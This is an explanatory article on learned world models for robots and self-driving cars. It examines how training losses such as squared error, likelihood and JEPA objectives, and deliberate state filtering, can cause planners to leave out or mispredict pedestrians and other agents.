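# Learned world models that leave out other agents, and what this does to planning

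## What is a learned world model, and how can it leave people out?

A learned world model is a computer model trained on recorded experience to predict how a scene will change, usually given the actions that a robot, vehicle or piece of software might take. A planner is a procedure that compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of world models to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small models of reality. Engineers now use learned world models to control robot arms, steer mobile robots and test self-driving cars.

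Many of the places where such systems work also contain other agents, meaning people, animals, vehicles or robots that choose their own actions. People are harder to predict than walls because they may move, so training for accurate prediction might produce a model that represents them poorly or leaves them out. A planner that relies on the model would then choose actions as if the people were absent, or as if nothing that happened to them mattered. The evidence on whether this happens is scattered across video prediction, driving research and robotics.

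Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves the term for predictive models whose outputs are used for control, planning, simulation, evaluation or generating training data. A program that only makes plausible video does not qualify. The narrower sense is more useful here because a video can't injure anyone unless a system acts on it.

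### The loop, in a corridor

Imagine a delivery robot in a hospital corridor two metres wide. It has to reach a room at the far end, and a woman is walking towards it. The robot's camera supplies an observation, which is only a partial view: the pixels show where she is, but not that she is about to turn into a doorway. An encoder, usually a neural network, compresses the image into a latent state, a list of numbers that serves as the model's internal description of the scene. The model takes this latent state together with a possible action, say half a metre forward, and predicts the next latent state. In symbols,

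zₜ = e(hₜ),  ẑₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | zₜ, aₜ),

where hₜ is the history of observations and actions so far, e is the encoder, aₜ is the action and p is the learned distribution over what comes next. A cost function then turns the prediction into a number, low when the robot is near its room and high, if the designers thought to include it, when the robot touches someone. Feeding the prediction back in with a second action gives a third state, and so on. One such imagined future is a rollout.

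The latent state is the model's representation of the corridor, and is easy to confuse with the corridor itself. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, stresses that the encoder builds this state from what the system has seen and done, and that training may preserve features that are easy to predict while discarding ones that matter for control. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, add that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. In the corridor, that variable could be the woman. She affects the plan only if the latent state includes information about her, the predictions retain it, and it affects the cost.

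### Latent, video and trajectory models

Engineers use world models in three ways. A planner can query the model while the robot is running. A learning algorithm can use the model to train a policy, a rule that maps observations directly to actions. Or a company can use the model to test a system it built some other way.

Latent models predict only the compressed state, which according to the survey *World Models* (2026) is typically less computationally demanding than predicting pixels and more useful for planning. The Dreamer systems use such a model to train a policy. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without any practice in the game itself. The game-playing system MuZero instead plans by searching a tree of possible moves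 with a model that predicts rewards and values and never reconstructs the screen.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the latent state of the next observation rather than its pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, added a predictor trained on under 62 hours of robot video, and used the result to plan for real robot arms. They consider it an advantage that the approach ignores "unpredictable details" such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Whether the training loss also leads a model to ignore pedestrians is a separate question.

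It is hard to check whether a latent model's predictions include people. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 8 billion parameters. Seeing what it predicted required training a second model, a decoder, to turn latent states back into pictures. The decoder also fills in motion between the predicted frames, so a person who appears in such a picture may come partly from the decoder.

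Video models predict what a camera would see, and some are used for planning. In *Navigation World Models*, Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained one on footage from mobile robots and used it to choose routes, which makes it the closest real system to the corridor robot. They report that it struggles to simulate pedestrian motion, although it sometimes succeeds. Driving companies use video models more for testing. Waymo (2026) describes a model that generates camera and lidar data and can replay a recorded drive with a different action, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The answer depends heavily on how the simulated driver of the other car responds, and Waymo's engineers can also set other road users' behaviour by hand. The driving company Wayve also launched its GAIA-3 model for evaluation and validation (James, 2025).

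Trajectory models leave out appearance and keep a list of road users or pedestrians, each with a position and a predicted path. *InCrowdFormer* (2023) predicts how people in a crowd move on the ground plane, using a camera carried among them. A driving planner can check a candidate manoeuvre directly against such paths, and a simulator can use them to generate traffic. These models have the advantage of representing people explicitly, but they include only the people an earlier stage has detected. Wang and colleagues write that these models tend to miss rare objects, hidden objects and alternative futures.

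A gap in how a world model represents other agents causes different problems depending on how the model is used. In planning, it distorts the choice made at that moment. A policy trained inside a faulty model no longer uses the model on the road, but it can keep the behavior it learned there. If a policy is tested inside a model whose pedestrians always behave well, it can pass even if it drives badly.

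### Model-predictive control

Most of the planning systems above use model-predictive control. The corridor robot's planner would sample several hundred sequences of speeds and turns, roll each one out in the world model and score the results. It would keep the best few, sample new sequences close to them, and repeat this several times (a search procedure called the cross-entropy method). The robot would then execute only the first action of the best sequence, take a new image and plan again.

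V-JEPA 2's planner looked one step ahead, drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, and took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. A video model that Assran and colleagues tested for comparison took four minutes per action with a tenth as many samples.

Replanning after every action is a safeguard, because a wrong prediction about the woman lasts only until the next image. How much it protects her depends on how long planning takes. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, she covers some 22 metres in 16 seconds. The arms in these experiments worked at tables and could wait. Planning with RoboJEPA on many graphics cards takes several seconds, which Zholus and colleagues say is not real time.

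The cost function deserves as much attention as the prediction. RoboJEPA's planner chooses the actions that minimise

‖ẑₜ₊ₕ − z_goal‖₁,

the summed absolute difference between the latent state predicted h steps ahead and the latent state of a single goal photograph. Nothing in between enters the score. A corridor robot with this cost could brush past the woman at step three, and if she were out of view by step ten the plan would look perfect. If someone took the goal photograph in an empty corridor, a person in the final predicted frame would raise the cost, but only as clutter that spoils the match.

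Bar and colleagues' formula accounts for safety with a large penalty on any predicted state outside a permitted set. Their constraint experiments restricted only the order of the robot's own movements, such as going forward before turning, by setting the forbidden actions to zero instead of using the penalty. A penalty for states in which the robot touches someone would work only if the rollout contained that person.

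RoboJEPA also makes only one deterministic prediction per step, so if the woman might go left or right, a single rollout cannot show both. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) traces failures of latent planners to scoring each plan as if the environment were deterministic.

### Four kinds of omission

"Leaving people out" covers several different faults, and they push the robot in different directions.

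The woman may be *absent from the state*. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes two ways in which a latent model can miss a hazard. In an estimation gap, the latent state fails to encode something that is hard to observe, such as temperature in an ordinary colour image. In a prediction gap, the latent state registers the failure once it has happened, but the model could not predict it, as with a spill from a bottle that may or may not have been full. In the corridor, there would be an estimation gap if the encoder dropped a woman half hidden by a linen trolley, and a prediction gap if a woman stepped out of a closed door. Either way, every rollout shows an empty corridor, and the plan that scores best is full speed down the middle. Replanning can make up for the prediction gap if the robot can still brake when she appears, but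 it doesn't help if the encoder drops her from every frame.

She may be *present but non-reactive*, following a fixed path whatever the ego (the robot or vehicle that is planning) does. The planner steers around her, which is often good enough in an open lobby. In a narrow corridor, it can fail in two opposite ways. If her predicted path fills the gap, no rollout gets past her, and the robot stops in front of someone who would have moved over. If the robot swings left to pass and she, anticipating this, steps to the same side, they meet in a space the model predicted would be clear. Some designers choose this simplification deliberately and treat other people as exogenous, meaning that the ego's actions don't affect them.

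Or she may *react too benignly*. In every rollout she sees the robot, steps aside and lets it through. Since the plan isn't penalized for making her move, the planner sends the robot straight at her. A model can learn this error from accurate recordings. Suppose human operators drove the robot by remote control, and went fast only when a pedestrian had looked at the robot and begun to make room. If the model's inputs don't capture that glance, the data show fast driving followed by people moving aside, and the planner will use speed to clear the corridor. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model of what followed an action in the records, p(Y | H, A), is not automatically a model of what the action would cause, p(Y | H, do(A)).

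Finally, the model may *predict her movements correctly but leave out what she wants or suffers*. Suppose she is on crutches, and the model predicts her position and reactions perfectly. The robot's quickest collision-free route makes her flatten herself against the wall. The planner counts the two seconds this route saves but not her discomfort, because the model leaves it out.

Some researchers want world models to cover minds. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes mental and social worlds among the things to simulate. It gives the example of someone who decides whether to help a crying person by imagining the outcomes: she stops crying, she keeps crying but is grateful, or the helper ends up exhausted. But the person deciding is "possibly self-serving" and picks the outcome with the best expected reward. A planner whose model predicts distress correctly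 would therefore still be indifferent to it unless the cost function gave it some weight. Other people's distress can be left out of the model, the cost function or both.

### The chain of claims

The worry about learned world models and other agents is a chain of claims. People are variable, so training neglects them, so plans ignore them, and so their interests suffer. Each step sounds natural if the previous one is accepted, which is a good reason to test them separately. Wang and colleagues, whose survey draws on 163 works, name the scarcity of studies that follow a prediction through to its consequence as one of the survey's main limitations. They also insist that evidence about a model, its planner, executed behaviour and long-term operation does not automatically carry over from one level to the next.

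Showing that training neglects people *because* they are variable would require comparing how well models predict people and other things, and ruling out other causes. The evidence so far is mixed. Bar and colleagues expect longer context and more training data to fix their model's trouble with pedestrians. If they are right, the cause is limited resources rather than the training objective. Zholus and colleagues found that abilities appeared in order as training compute grew: moving the arm, then holding an object, then getting around a fixed obstacle, then pushing something across a table. None of those tasks involved a second agent, so the results don't show where predicting a person would fall in that order.

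V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that latent prediction can retain human behaviour. A small classifier trained on top of it predicted human actions one second ahead in kitchen videos. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, against 27.6% for the best earlier system. However, the cooks wore the cameras, so the classifier was predicting the wearer's own next action. The result is weaker evidence that latent prediction can retain the behaviour of other people, such as a stranger coming down a corridor.

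Finding out whether a model's errors affect the plan takes a different test, because most prediction errors are harmless. If the model gets the colour of the woman's coat wrong, the robot drives the same way. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical when it changes a safety-relevant relation between plans, such as which are feasible or which ranks as safest. A study that reports only blurry pedestrians has not shown that the errors are decision-critical.

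Whether a robot's world model includes the woman does not by itself determine how the robot treats her. A separate emergency brake may stop the robot in time even if its planner ignores her, so a clean safety record doesn't show that the model includes her. And a robot with a flawless model of her can still treat her badly if its designers left her convenience and comfort out of the planner's objective. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, finds no existing benchmark adequate for judging a world model before safety-critical use.

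## Does training neglect what is hard to predict?

World models use several different losses, the formulas that turn a model's errors into a number for training to reduce. Whether training neglects people because their behavior is hard to predict depends on the loss.

"Hard to predict" also covers several difficulties. A pedestrian's next move may be random given everything the camera shows. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data doesn't reduce. She may also move in a regular way but change a lot between frames, or be so small in the picture that errors in predicting her add little to the training loss. Some of the clearest failures in the research involve objects that moved without any randomness.

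### Squared error and the average pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. A moment later she has either stepped 2 metres into the road or stayed put, with equal chance, and nothing in the picture shows which it will be. A model that must give a single number ŷ for her position has an expected squared error of

½(ŷ − 0)² + ½(ŷ − 2)² = (ŷ − 1)² + 1.

The best prediction is therefore 1 metre, a position she never occupies. Predicting either real outcome would double the loss. If a car's path covers the strip from 1.5 to 3.5 metres out, a planner using this prediction detects no conflict, although half the time she will be in the car's way.

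If a pedestrian steps 2 metres into the road only one time in ten and otherwise stays on the kerb, the prediction that minimises squared error is 0.2 metres, which leaves her almost on the kerb. The rarer outcome still has some effect, but squared error pulls the prediction towards the more common one, and on a road the rarer outcome is often the dangerous one. A video model trained this way averages each pixel in the same way. It produces a half-transparent figure in both places when the outcomes are equally likely, but only a faint tint on the road when she steps out one time in ten.

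Minimizing squared error amounts to assuming that outcomes form a bell curve of fixed width around the prediction, which *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) shows for latent predictors. This assumption is a poor fit when there are two distinct possible outcomes. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. The average of the two routes runs through the obstacle, and widening the bell curve leaves its peak there.

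### Small people in large frames

A pixel loss usually gives every pixel the same weight, so leaving out a small object adds little to it. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 1,000 of the 163,840 pixels in a 512 by 320 frame, or 0.6%. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and her coat differs from the wall behind her by 0.2. Predicting wall where she should be adds 0.2² × 0.006, or about 0.00024, to the mean squared error. A brightness error of 0.016 across the whole frame would add the same amount.

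A reconstruction loss gives little weight to a small, low-contrast road user, regardless of how predictable that person is, and would give just as little to a bollard of the same size and contrast. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) mentions this as the "object-vanishing" problem, in which reconstruction losses don't distinguish important objects from unimportant ones. One remedy is to give extra weight to the pixels inside a box drawn around each road user.

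A model with spare capacity can still lower its loss a little by drawing a person correctly, even if she carries little weight in that loss. She is more likely to be left out when capacity runs short. In *VJEPA*, Huang mixed a four-number signal with a distractor that had up to 64 times its variance, and gave each model only four latent numbers. At the highest noise level, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct its input kept enough information to recover about 50% of the signal's variance, while a JEPA reached 93%. The autoencoder had used its capacity on the distractor. The data were synthetic and the models linear, but the lesson for pixel losses is that a model short of capacity keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation in the picture.

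### Learning how uncertain to be

Some models predict a variance along with the mean, so that they can be confident about a wall and unsure about a pedestrian. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian,

L = ½ log σ̂² + (y − μ̂)² / 2σ̂²,

where μ̂ is the predicted mean and σ̂² the predicted variance. The gradient that corrects the mean is (μ̂ − y)/σ̂². An error of one unit therefore gets a weight of 100 where the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, and a weight of 0.25 where it predicts 2, which is 400 times less. Errors are usually bigger where the standard deviation is bigger, so the difference in practice is smaller. With typical errors of 0.1 and 2, the correction is 20 times weaker for the uncertain case.

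In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network to fit a sine wave with very little noise. It found the right curve in about 100,000 updates with squared error, but with the Gaussian loss it still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million. The network had started with a poor fit in that region and predicted a high variance there, which reduced the weight of the data that could have improved the fit. In effect, training sampled points from the region about a hundred times less often than it should have.

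In principle, the true mean still minimises the Gaussian loss, so the neglect comes from the training process rather than the loss's minimum. It can therefore be corrected, but it can still do harm. On ObjectSlide, a dataset of object movements, Seitzer and colleagues found that the network had treated a fraction of the data as uncertain instead of learning to predict it. These were "the most important data points", because they captured the physical interactions. Encounters between pedestrians and cars would probably be neglected in the same way, although Seitzer and colleagues did not test such data.

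Their correction, called β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ̂^(2β) and holds that factor constant when computing the gradient. The correction to the mean becomes

(μ̂ − y) / σ̂^(2−2β).

Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They found that β = 0.5 was generally the best compromise, though they don't recommend one value for every task. At 0.5, the 400-fold difference shrinks to 20-fold. Pedestrian motion is both noisy and difficult to learn, and only the noise is a good reason to lower a point's weight.

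### How a JEPA can lower its loss by leaving things out

The losses so far compare a prediction with something fixed, such as a recorded position or picture. A JEPA compares its prediction with its own encoding of the next observation:

L = E‖g(e(xₜ)) − e(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(e(xₜ)).

Here e is the encoder, g is the predictor, and R is a penalty with weight λ. Training adjusts both the prediction and the target it is compared with. For example, suppose one feature is a coin flip at every step, with values +1 and −1. If the latent state includes it, the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is always 1. If the encoder leaves it out, that error disappears. A model that predicts pixels can't remove the error this way, because training can't change the recorded picture.

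By the same logic, an encoder that gave the same output for every image would have no prediction error. The penalty R prevents this collapse, for example by requiring latent states to vary enough across a batch of examples. The easiest way to keep both the prediction error and R low is to fill the latent state with features that differ between videos but barely change within each one.

Designers often want a model to discard unpredictable detail, such as the leaves that V-JEPA 2 ignores, and some filter out other agents on purpose. Discarding an unpredictable feature is a problem when that feature is also important.

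Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built a very simple test case. Each image was 12 by 12 pixels, with a small patch in one corner that was light or dark at random and a background that changed in a regular way. The patch alone determined which action earned a reward. After training, Pendharkar fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the patch was light or dark from the latent state. The probe was right 51% of the time on the JEPA's latent state, against 50% for guessing. Enlarging the latent state from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised that only to 56%. The probe was right every time on a model trained to reconstruct the image.

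This result seems to support the claim that training neglects unpredictable features, but randomness can't be the whole explanation. In the same experiment, the JEPA also lost a patch that the agent's own action controlled, even when its predictor received the action and could in principle have worked out the patch's next value. Predictability did matter in a different set of images, where the probe recovered the patch every time when it never changed and 61% of the time when it was a coin flip. However, a patch that never changes is also as slow as possible, so slowness could also explain that difference.

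### Clouds, cacti and a lost ball

Sobal and colleagues had found a bias towards slow features four years earlier. They trained models on a million short videos of a single dot moving around a square, with background noise added in some experiments. The predictor received each movement of the dot as an action, and a linear probe tested whether the learned representations contained the dot's position. The JEPA models left out noise that changed in every frame and kept the dot's position, but they lost the position when the noise stayed the same throughout a video. Models trained by reconstruction kept it with both kinds of noise, except at the highest brightness.

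This follows from the formula. Suppose the encoder copies a few values from the fixed background. They are the same in the next frame, so the prediction error is zero. They differ between videos and are independent of each other, so the penalty against collapse is also zero. The encoder therefore gets a perfect score with no information about the dot. The dot was predictable too, since the predictor had the exact distance it would move, but the encoder left it out because the background was easier to predict.

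From this, Sobal and colleagues conjectured that a JEPA trained on dash-cam videos might focus on cloud patterns, which are easy to predict, "rather than trying to learn the traffic participants' behavior". They had not tested this on driving videos, only on the dot.

Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, came close to reproducing it in simple video games. They trained LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA, on a version of Pong with a ball, two bats and a scoreboard. They then used a more powerful probe to measure what was left in the latent state, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. With default settings, the probe's error was 0.003 for the game score, 0.999 for the ball and 1.002 for the bats. An untrained network with random weights did far better on the ball, at 0.143, so training had removed information that was initially present.

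Tuning the settings mostly fixed the problem in Pong, lowering the probe's error to 0.163 for the ball and 0.018 for the bats. But in a second game, in which a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus, the tuned model encoded the clouds well (0.059) and lost the cactus almost completely (0.990). All the games followed fixed rules with no randomness once they had started, so the objects these models lost moved fast but not randomly. With default settings, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then climbed back to 1, while the training loss curve showed no sign of a problem.

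The same study shows another way to lose other agents. Some JEPAs prevent collapse by training a small extra network to guess the agent's action from two consecutive latent states. This preserves whatever the agent controls. In Pong it kept the bats (0.002) and lost the ball (1.001), and in a golf game it kept the player's ball and lost the moving obstacles. A robot does not control pedestrians, so its model would probably lose them too. Karmann and colleagues instead trained the latent state to predict visual changes between frames, using the same encoder and predictor. It then retained the Pong ball (0.005), the cactus (0.011) and the moving obstacles (at most 0.095).

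More footage may not help. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) repeated the moving-dot experiment and extended it to film of a real pendulum with artificial noise added. They used contrastive losses, which reward a model for telling the true future apart from wrong ones. When the wrong futures came from other videos, the model could pick out the right one from its fixed background alone, and more or longer videos did not improve the result. Taking the wrong futures from other moments of the same video largely removed the problem, because every option then had the same background. Dash-cam footage has many such fixed features, including the lighting and the dust on the lens.

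### When an unpredictable feature is worth keeping

In these accounts, each feature is kept or dropped on its own. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that a JEPA selects features as a set, and that an unpredictable feature can be kept because it helps predict the others. Their example is a traffic light, whose next colour may be random but whose present colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will set off.

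They write Yₜ(S) for the values of a set of features S at time t. Among the sets that fit the latent state, they prove that an ideally trained JEPA selects the one with the greatest mutual information between its present and next values,

S* = arg max I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S)),

which is the same as minimising

H(Yₜ₊₁(S) | Xₜ) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁(S) | Yₜ(S)).

The first term is the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains even when the whole current image Xₜ is known. The second is the information the image gives about those next values beyond what the set's present values give. A random two-colour traffic light adds one bit to the first term. If the cyclist is in the set, including the light can reduce the second term by up to one bit, which at best cancels the increase in the first. The chosen set may still include the light, because all candidate sets must hold the same amount of information,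 and another feature in its place might add uncertainty without helping to predict anything.

To test this, they trained JEPAs on collages of small photographs with a two-colour light beside them. At each step one of two photographs changed, and they varied how reliably the light determined which one. The light stayed random throughout, but a probe could read it from the latent state more accurately as it became more useful for predicting the photographs. In another experiment they strengthened the link between one pair of photographs, and the model began to lose information about a different pair that had not changed. So whether a model retains a feature depends partly on what else is in the footage.

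The theory also accounts for the lost Pong ball. A scoreboard hardly changes from one frame to the next, so its current value nearly determines its next one, which isn't true of the ball's position. What counts as slow depends on the time between frames. This matters for pedestrians, who are less unpredictable than they seem. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so at ten frames a second her current position nearly determines her next one. Her presence may therefore be easy to predict, even though her decision to step off the kerb is much harder to predict. Her presence may also help to predict other things, such as the movement of a car braking for her.

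Levy and colleagues also suggest that giving the predictor the agent's action makes features affected by that action more worthwhile to encode, though they have not tested this with real actions. If so, a robot's world model should favour people who react to the robot over people who don't, such as someone crossing far ahead. The evidence for the theory comes from latent states of just three numbers, and the experiments test the direction of each effect but not how large it would be in a full-sized model trained on natural video.

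### Position without velocity

A model can encode where a person is and still have no idea which way she is going. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, prove this for JEPAs whose encoder takes one frame at a time. A sharp still image depends only on where everything is at that instant, q. The latent state is computed from the image, so it too depends only on q, and it can't carry any information about velocity that q does not already give away. A bigger network or longer training makes no difference. The best available prediction is then

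E[zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ],

the average over every velocity consistent with the picture. For a ball that might be rolling left or right, this is the average pedestrian again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the released LeWorldModel networks on four simulated benchmarks, such as pushing a block across a table. Linear probes recovered positions accurately, with R² between 0.94 and 0.98, but did no better than chance on velocity, even when given three consecutive latent states. They then ran pairs of simulations that began with identical images but opposite velocities. In the block-pushing task, the true paths were more than 230 pixels apart within six seconds, while the model's predictions separated by less than 1% as much. For this test they had to switch off the benchmark's heavy damping, which normally stops objects almost at once, so the original benchmark would hardly have exposed the fault.

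Giving the latent state a separate part for motion helped a planner that had to stop at a target. The planner finished 55% closer to the target on a simulated pendulum and 64% closer on a cart balancing a pole, but planning did not improve on the block-pushing benchmark.

It is unclear how much of this applies to people. A photograph of someone in mid-stride shows which way she is facing and perhaps that she is hurrying, so a single frame gives more information about her velocity than about a ball's. The proof also doesn't cover encoders that process several frames together, as V-JEPA's does. Where the proof applies, the consequences are serious, because a planner needs to respond differently to a woman walking towards the road and one backing away from it.

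### Models of the whole distribution

The best reply to the claim that variable things get neglected is that many models don't predict a single outcome. They learn a probability distribution, and their loss is the negative log-likelihood of what actually happened. A model that gave stepping out a probability of zero would suffer an infinite loss the first time someone stepped out. *MDN-VJEPA* applies the idea to latent states with a mixture of Gaussians,

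p(zₜ₊ₕ | zₜ) = Σₖ πₖ N(μₖ, Σₖ),

in which each component can stand for a separate future with its own probability πₖ. The left and right routes around the obstacle then remain separate, and so does a rare failure that would vanish in an average. In controlled experiments Huang found that planning with the full mixture led to substantially better decisions than planning with its mean.

Diffusion models, which generate most current AI video, start from noise and remove it in many small steps. Each step is trained on squared error, but a finished sample can still show one possible future instead of an average of them. For these models too, variability alone is therefore not a reason to expect other agents to be left out.

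There are limits to how far the reply goes. It applies to models that score their predictions against recorded positions or pixels. In *VJEPA* and *MDN-VJEPA* the likelihood is over latent states, which the encoder itself produces. If the encoder has dropped the pedestrian, no amount of probability over latent states will bring her back. *VJEPA*'s loss is

E[−log p(Z_T | Z_C, ξ_T)] + β KL(q(Z_T | x_T) ‖ p(Z_T)),

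where Z_C and Z_T are the latent states of the context and the target, ξ_T specifies which target to predict, and the second term keeps the encoding q of the target x_T close to a fixed prior. It expresses uncertainty about Z_T but doesn't say what Z_T must contain. It still filtered out most of the distractor in the noise experiment. That was the purpose, but the loss has no way of telling a distractor from a person.

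The other limit is how little a decision can affect the training loss. Suppose half of all pedestrians at a certain crossing step out, and a model predicts 50% for every one of them, whatever they are looking at. It loses one bit per pedestrian compared with a perfect forecaster. A model that has the overall rate right can never lose more than that, on average, on a yes-or-no decision. If only one in ten pedestrians steps out, the most it can lose is 0.47 bits on average. By comparison, a 512 by 320 colour frame contains 491,520 colour values, and predicting each of them better by a hundredth of a bit gains about 4,900 bits. If a pedestrian's decision comes up once in a thousand frames, predicting it perfectly gains at most a thousandth of a bit per frame on average. Likelihood depends only on probability, so a fatal step into the road counts no more than a harmless one with the same probability.

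With enough data and capacity, a model can learn both the texture and the decision, so the question is which it learns first and which it loses when data or capacity is short. Leaving a visible person out of the frame means getting all of her pixels wrong, which adds far more than one bit to the loss. Likelihood training therefore pushes a video model much harder to show a pedestrian than to predict correctly what she will do next, so mispredicting her behavior is probably the more common fault.

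Reward labels, which indicate what matters, can lead a model to keep information it would otherwise lose. When Pendharkar added them to 2% of the training data, the probe's accuracy on the lost patch rose from 51% to 77%. With labels on 5% of the data, it reached 100%.

### From toy scenes to traffic

None of these experiments involved a moving person or vehicle. The games, dots, collages and all but one of the pendulums were synthetic. The driving studies use more realistic data, and their results are less discouraging.

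In *JEPAhead*, Petrini, Pincinato and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained V-JEPA encoder and trained a new predictor to forecast its latent states four seconds ahead in a driving simulator. They compared the forecasts with persistence, the assumption that nothing changes after the last frame. When picking the true future from 591 candidates, the predictor was right 69.0% of the time and persistence 55.3%. In the same test for vehicles, the predictor's advantage at the longest horizon was 15 percentage points, so the encoder must have kept some information about vehicles. The forecasts were still rough. In parts of the image where one kind of object replaced another, they scored 0.16 out of 1 for identifying the new one, against 0.13 for persistence.

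*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested planning in real traffic, using recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. The planner rolled out 256 candidate paths and chose the one whose predicted latent state best matched a photograph of where the human driver had ended up. It scored 67.3 on the benchmark's full measure and 84.1 without the safety terms. The planner's objective had no safety term, so it could have scored the same even with every pedestrian perfectly encoded, and the difference between the two scores therefore doesn't show that the model left out road users.

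Sobal and colleagues' conjecture about clouds is still open. Both driving studies used a frozen encoder, so the new training could not make the encoder discard road users. However, Zhu and colleagues added a trainable layer that compresses the encoder's output and might lose some road users. A direct test would train the encoder and predictor together on dash-cam footage, then probe the latent state for clouds and for pedestrians.

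## When do designers remove other agents on purpose?

The losses above can drop other agents unintentionally, but designers also filter them out on purpose, usually for a sensible reason. A robot arm reaching for a cup doesn't need to track the television behind it, and a model that uses capacity on the television may lose track of the arm. Filters therefore try to separate what matters for the task from everything else that moves. Whether the model keeps people depends on how the designers define what matters, and some designers treat people as irrelevant, like the television.

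### The curtain and the bird

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent's actions can change it and whether it affects the reward, the score the agent tries to maximise. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) In the paper's example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant to the reward. The weather is relevant but uncontrollable, and a plane crossing the sky is neither relevant nor controllable. The moving curtain also scares away a bird, so the person's action affects the bird, but the bird makes no difference to the light. Opening the curtain is the best action whatever the weather, plane and bird do, so the paper treats all three as noise that a good world model should leave out.

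A pedestrian can land in any of the four cells. It depends on what the robot's reward counts and on how she behaves.

| What the reward counts | What the pedestrian does | Her cell |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | Walks behind a glass wall | Uncontrollable, irrelevant (the plane) |
| Progress only | Jumps clear as the robot approaches | Controllable, irrelevant (the bird) |
| Progress minus a penalty for contact | Keeps to a fixed path | Uncontrollable, relevant (the weather) |
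| Progress minus a penalty for contact | Stops or speeds up in response | Controllable, relevant (the curtain) |

It looks wrong to drop anything relevant to the reward, even if it is uncontrollable, and Wang, Du and colleagues do attach conditions. Call the part of the state that the model keeps x and the part it drops y. Nothing in x may influence y, nothing in y may influence x, and the reward must split into a sum,

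r = r_x(x) + r_y(y).

The expected reward of a plan is then E[Σ r_x] + E[Σ r_y]. No action affects the second term, so dropping y shifts every plan's total by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

A penalty for contact doesn't split this way, because it depends on where both the robot and the pedestrian are. Suppose the robot can go at once and take 10 seconds, or wait for her to pass and take 14. Whatever the robot does, there is a one in five chance that she steps into its path in the meantime, and contact counts as 100 extra seconds. Going at once has an expected total of 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 seconds, so waiting is better. Without her in the model, the totals are 10 and 14, so the robot goes at once. If the designers had instead added 100 seconds whenever she stepped out, wherever the robot was, the totals would be 30 and 34 with her in the model and 10 and 14 without her,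 and the robot would go at once in both cases.

By these conditions, a pedestrian whom the robot could hit belongs in x even if she never reacts. Training may not put her there. The *Denoised MDPs* loss is

L_recon + α(KL_x + β KL_y + β KL_z), with 0 < β ≤ 1,

where z holds things like the bird, and each KL term measures how much information a part takes from the image beyond what its own predictions supply. The first term is the error in reconstructing the images and rewards. When β is below 1, information costs less in y and z than in x, so training moves whatever it can out of x, and the policy sees only x. If contact is rare in the training data, keeping the pedestrian in x improves the reward predictions only slightly. A trained model could then move her out although the theory requires her to stay.

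### Two meanings of "uncontrollable"

In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) use the same four cells for driving, in a system called IFactor. The car's own speed and position are controllable and relevant, the music is controllable and irrelevant, and the distant scenery is neither. Surrounding vehicles and the weather are uncontrollable but relevant. They disagree with the conclusion of *Denoised MDPs* that a policy needs only what is both controllable and relevant, and argue that it needs everything that affects the reward, directly or indirectly.

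They also point out that other drivers respond to the car. If it tries to cut in, the others must decide whether to yield or block it. That sounds odd for something "uncontrollable", but their definition allows it. Write c for the relevant state of the ego, u for the relevant state of everyone else and a for the ego's action. Their model then has the form

cₜ ~ p( · | cₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),  uₜ ~ p( · | cₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁).

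The second formula omits the action but includes the ego's earlier state. Braking now changes the ego's speed at the next step, and that speed can change what the other drivers do one step later. Liu and colleagues use "uncontrollable" to mean only that the action has no direct effect, while *Denoised MDPs* uses it to mean that the ego has no effect at all.

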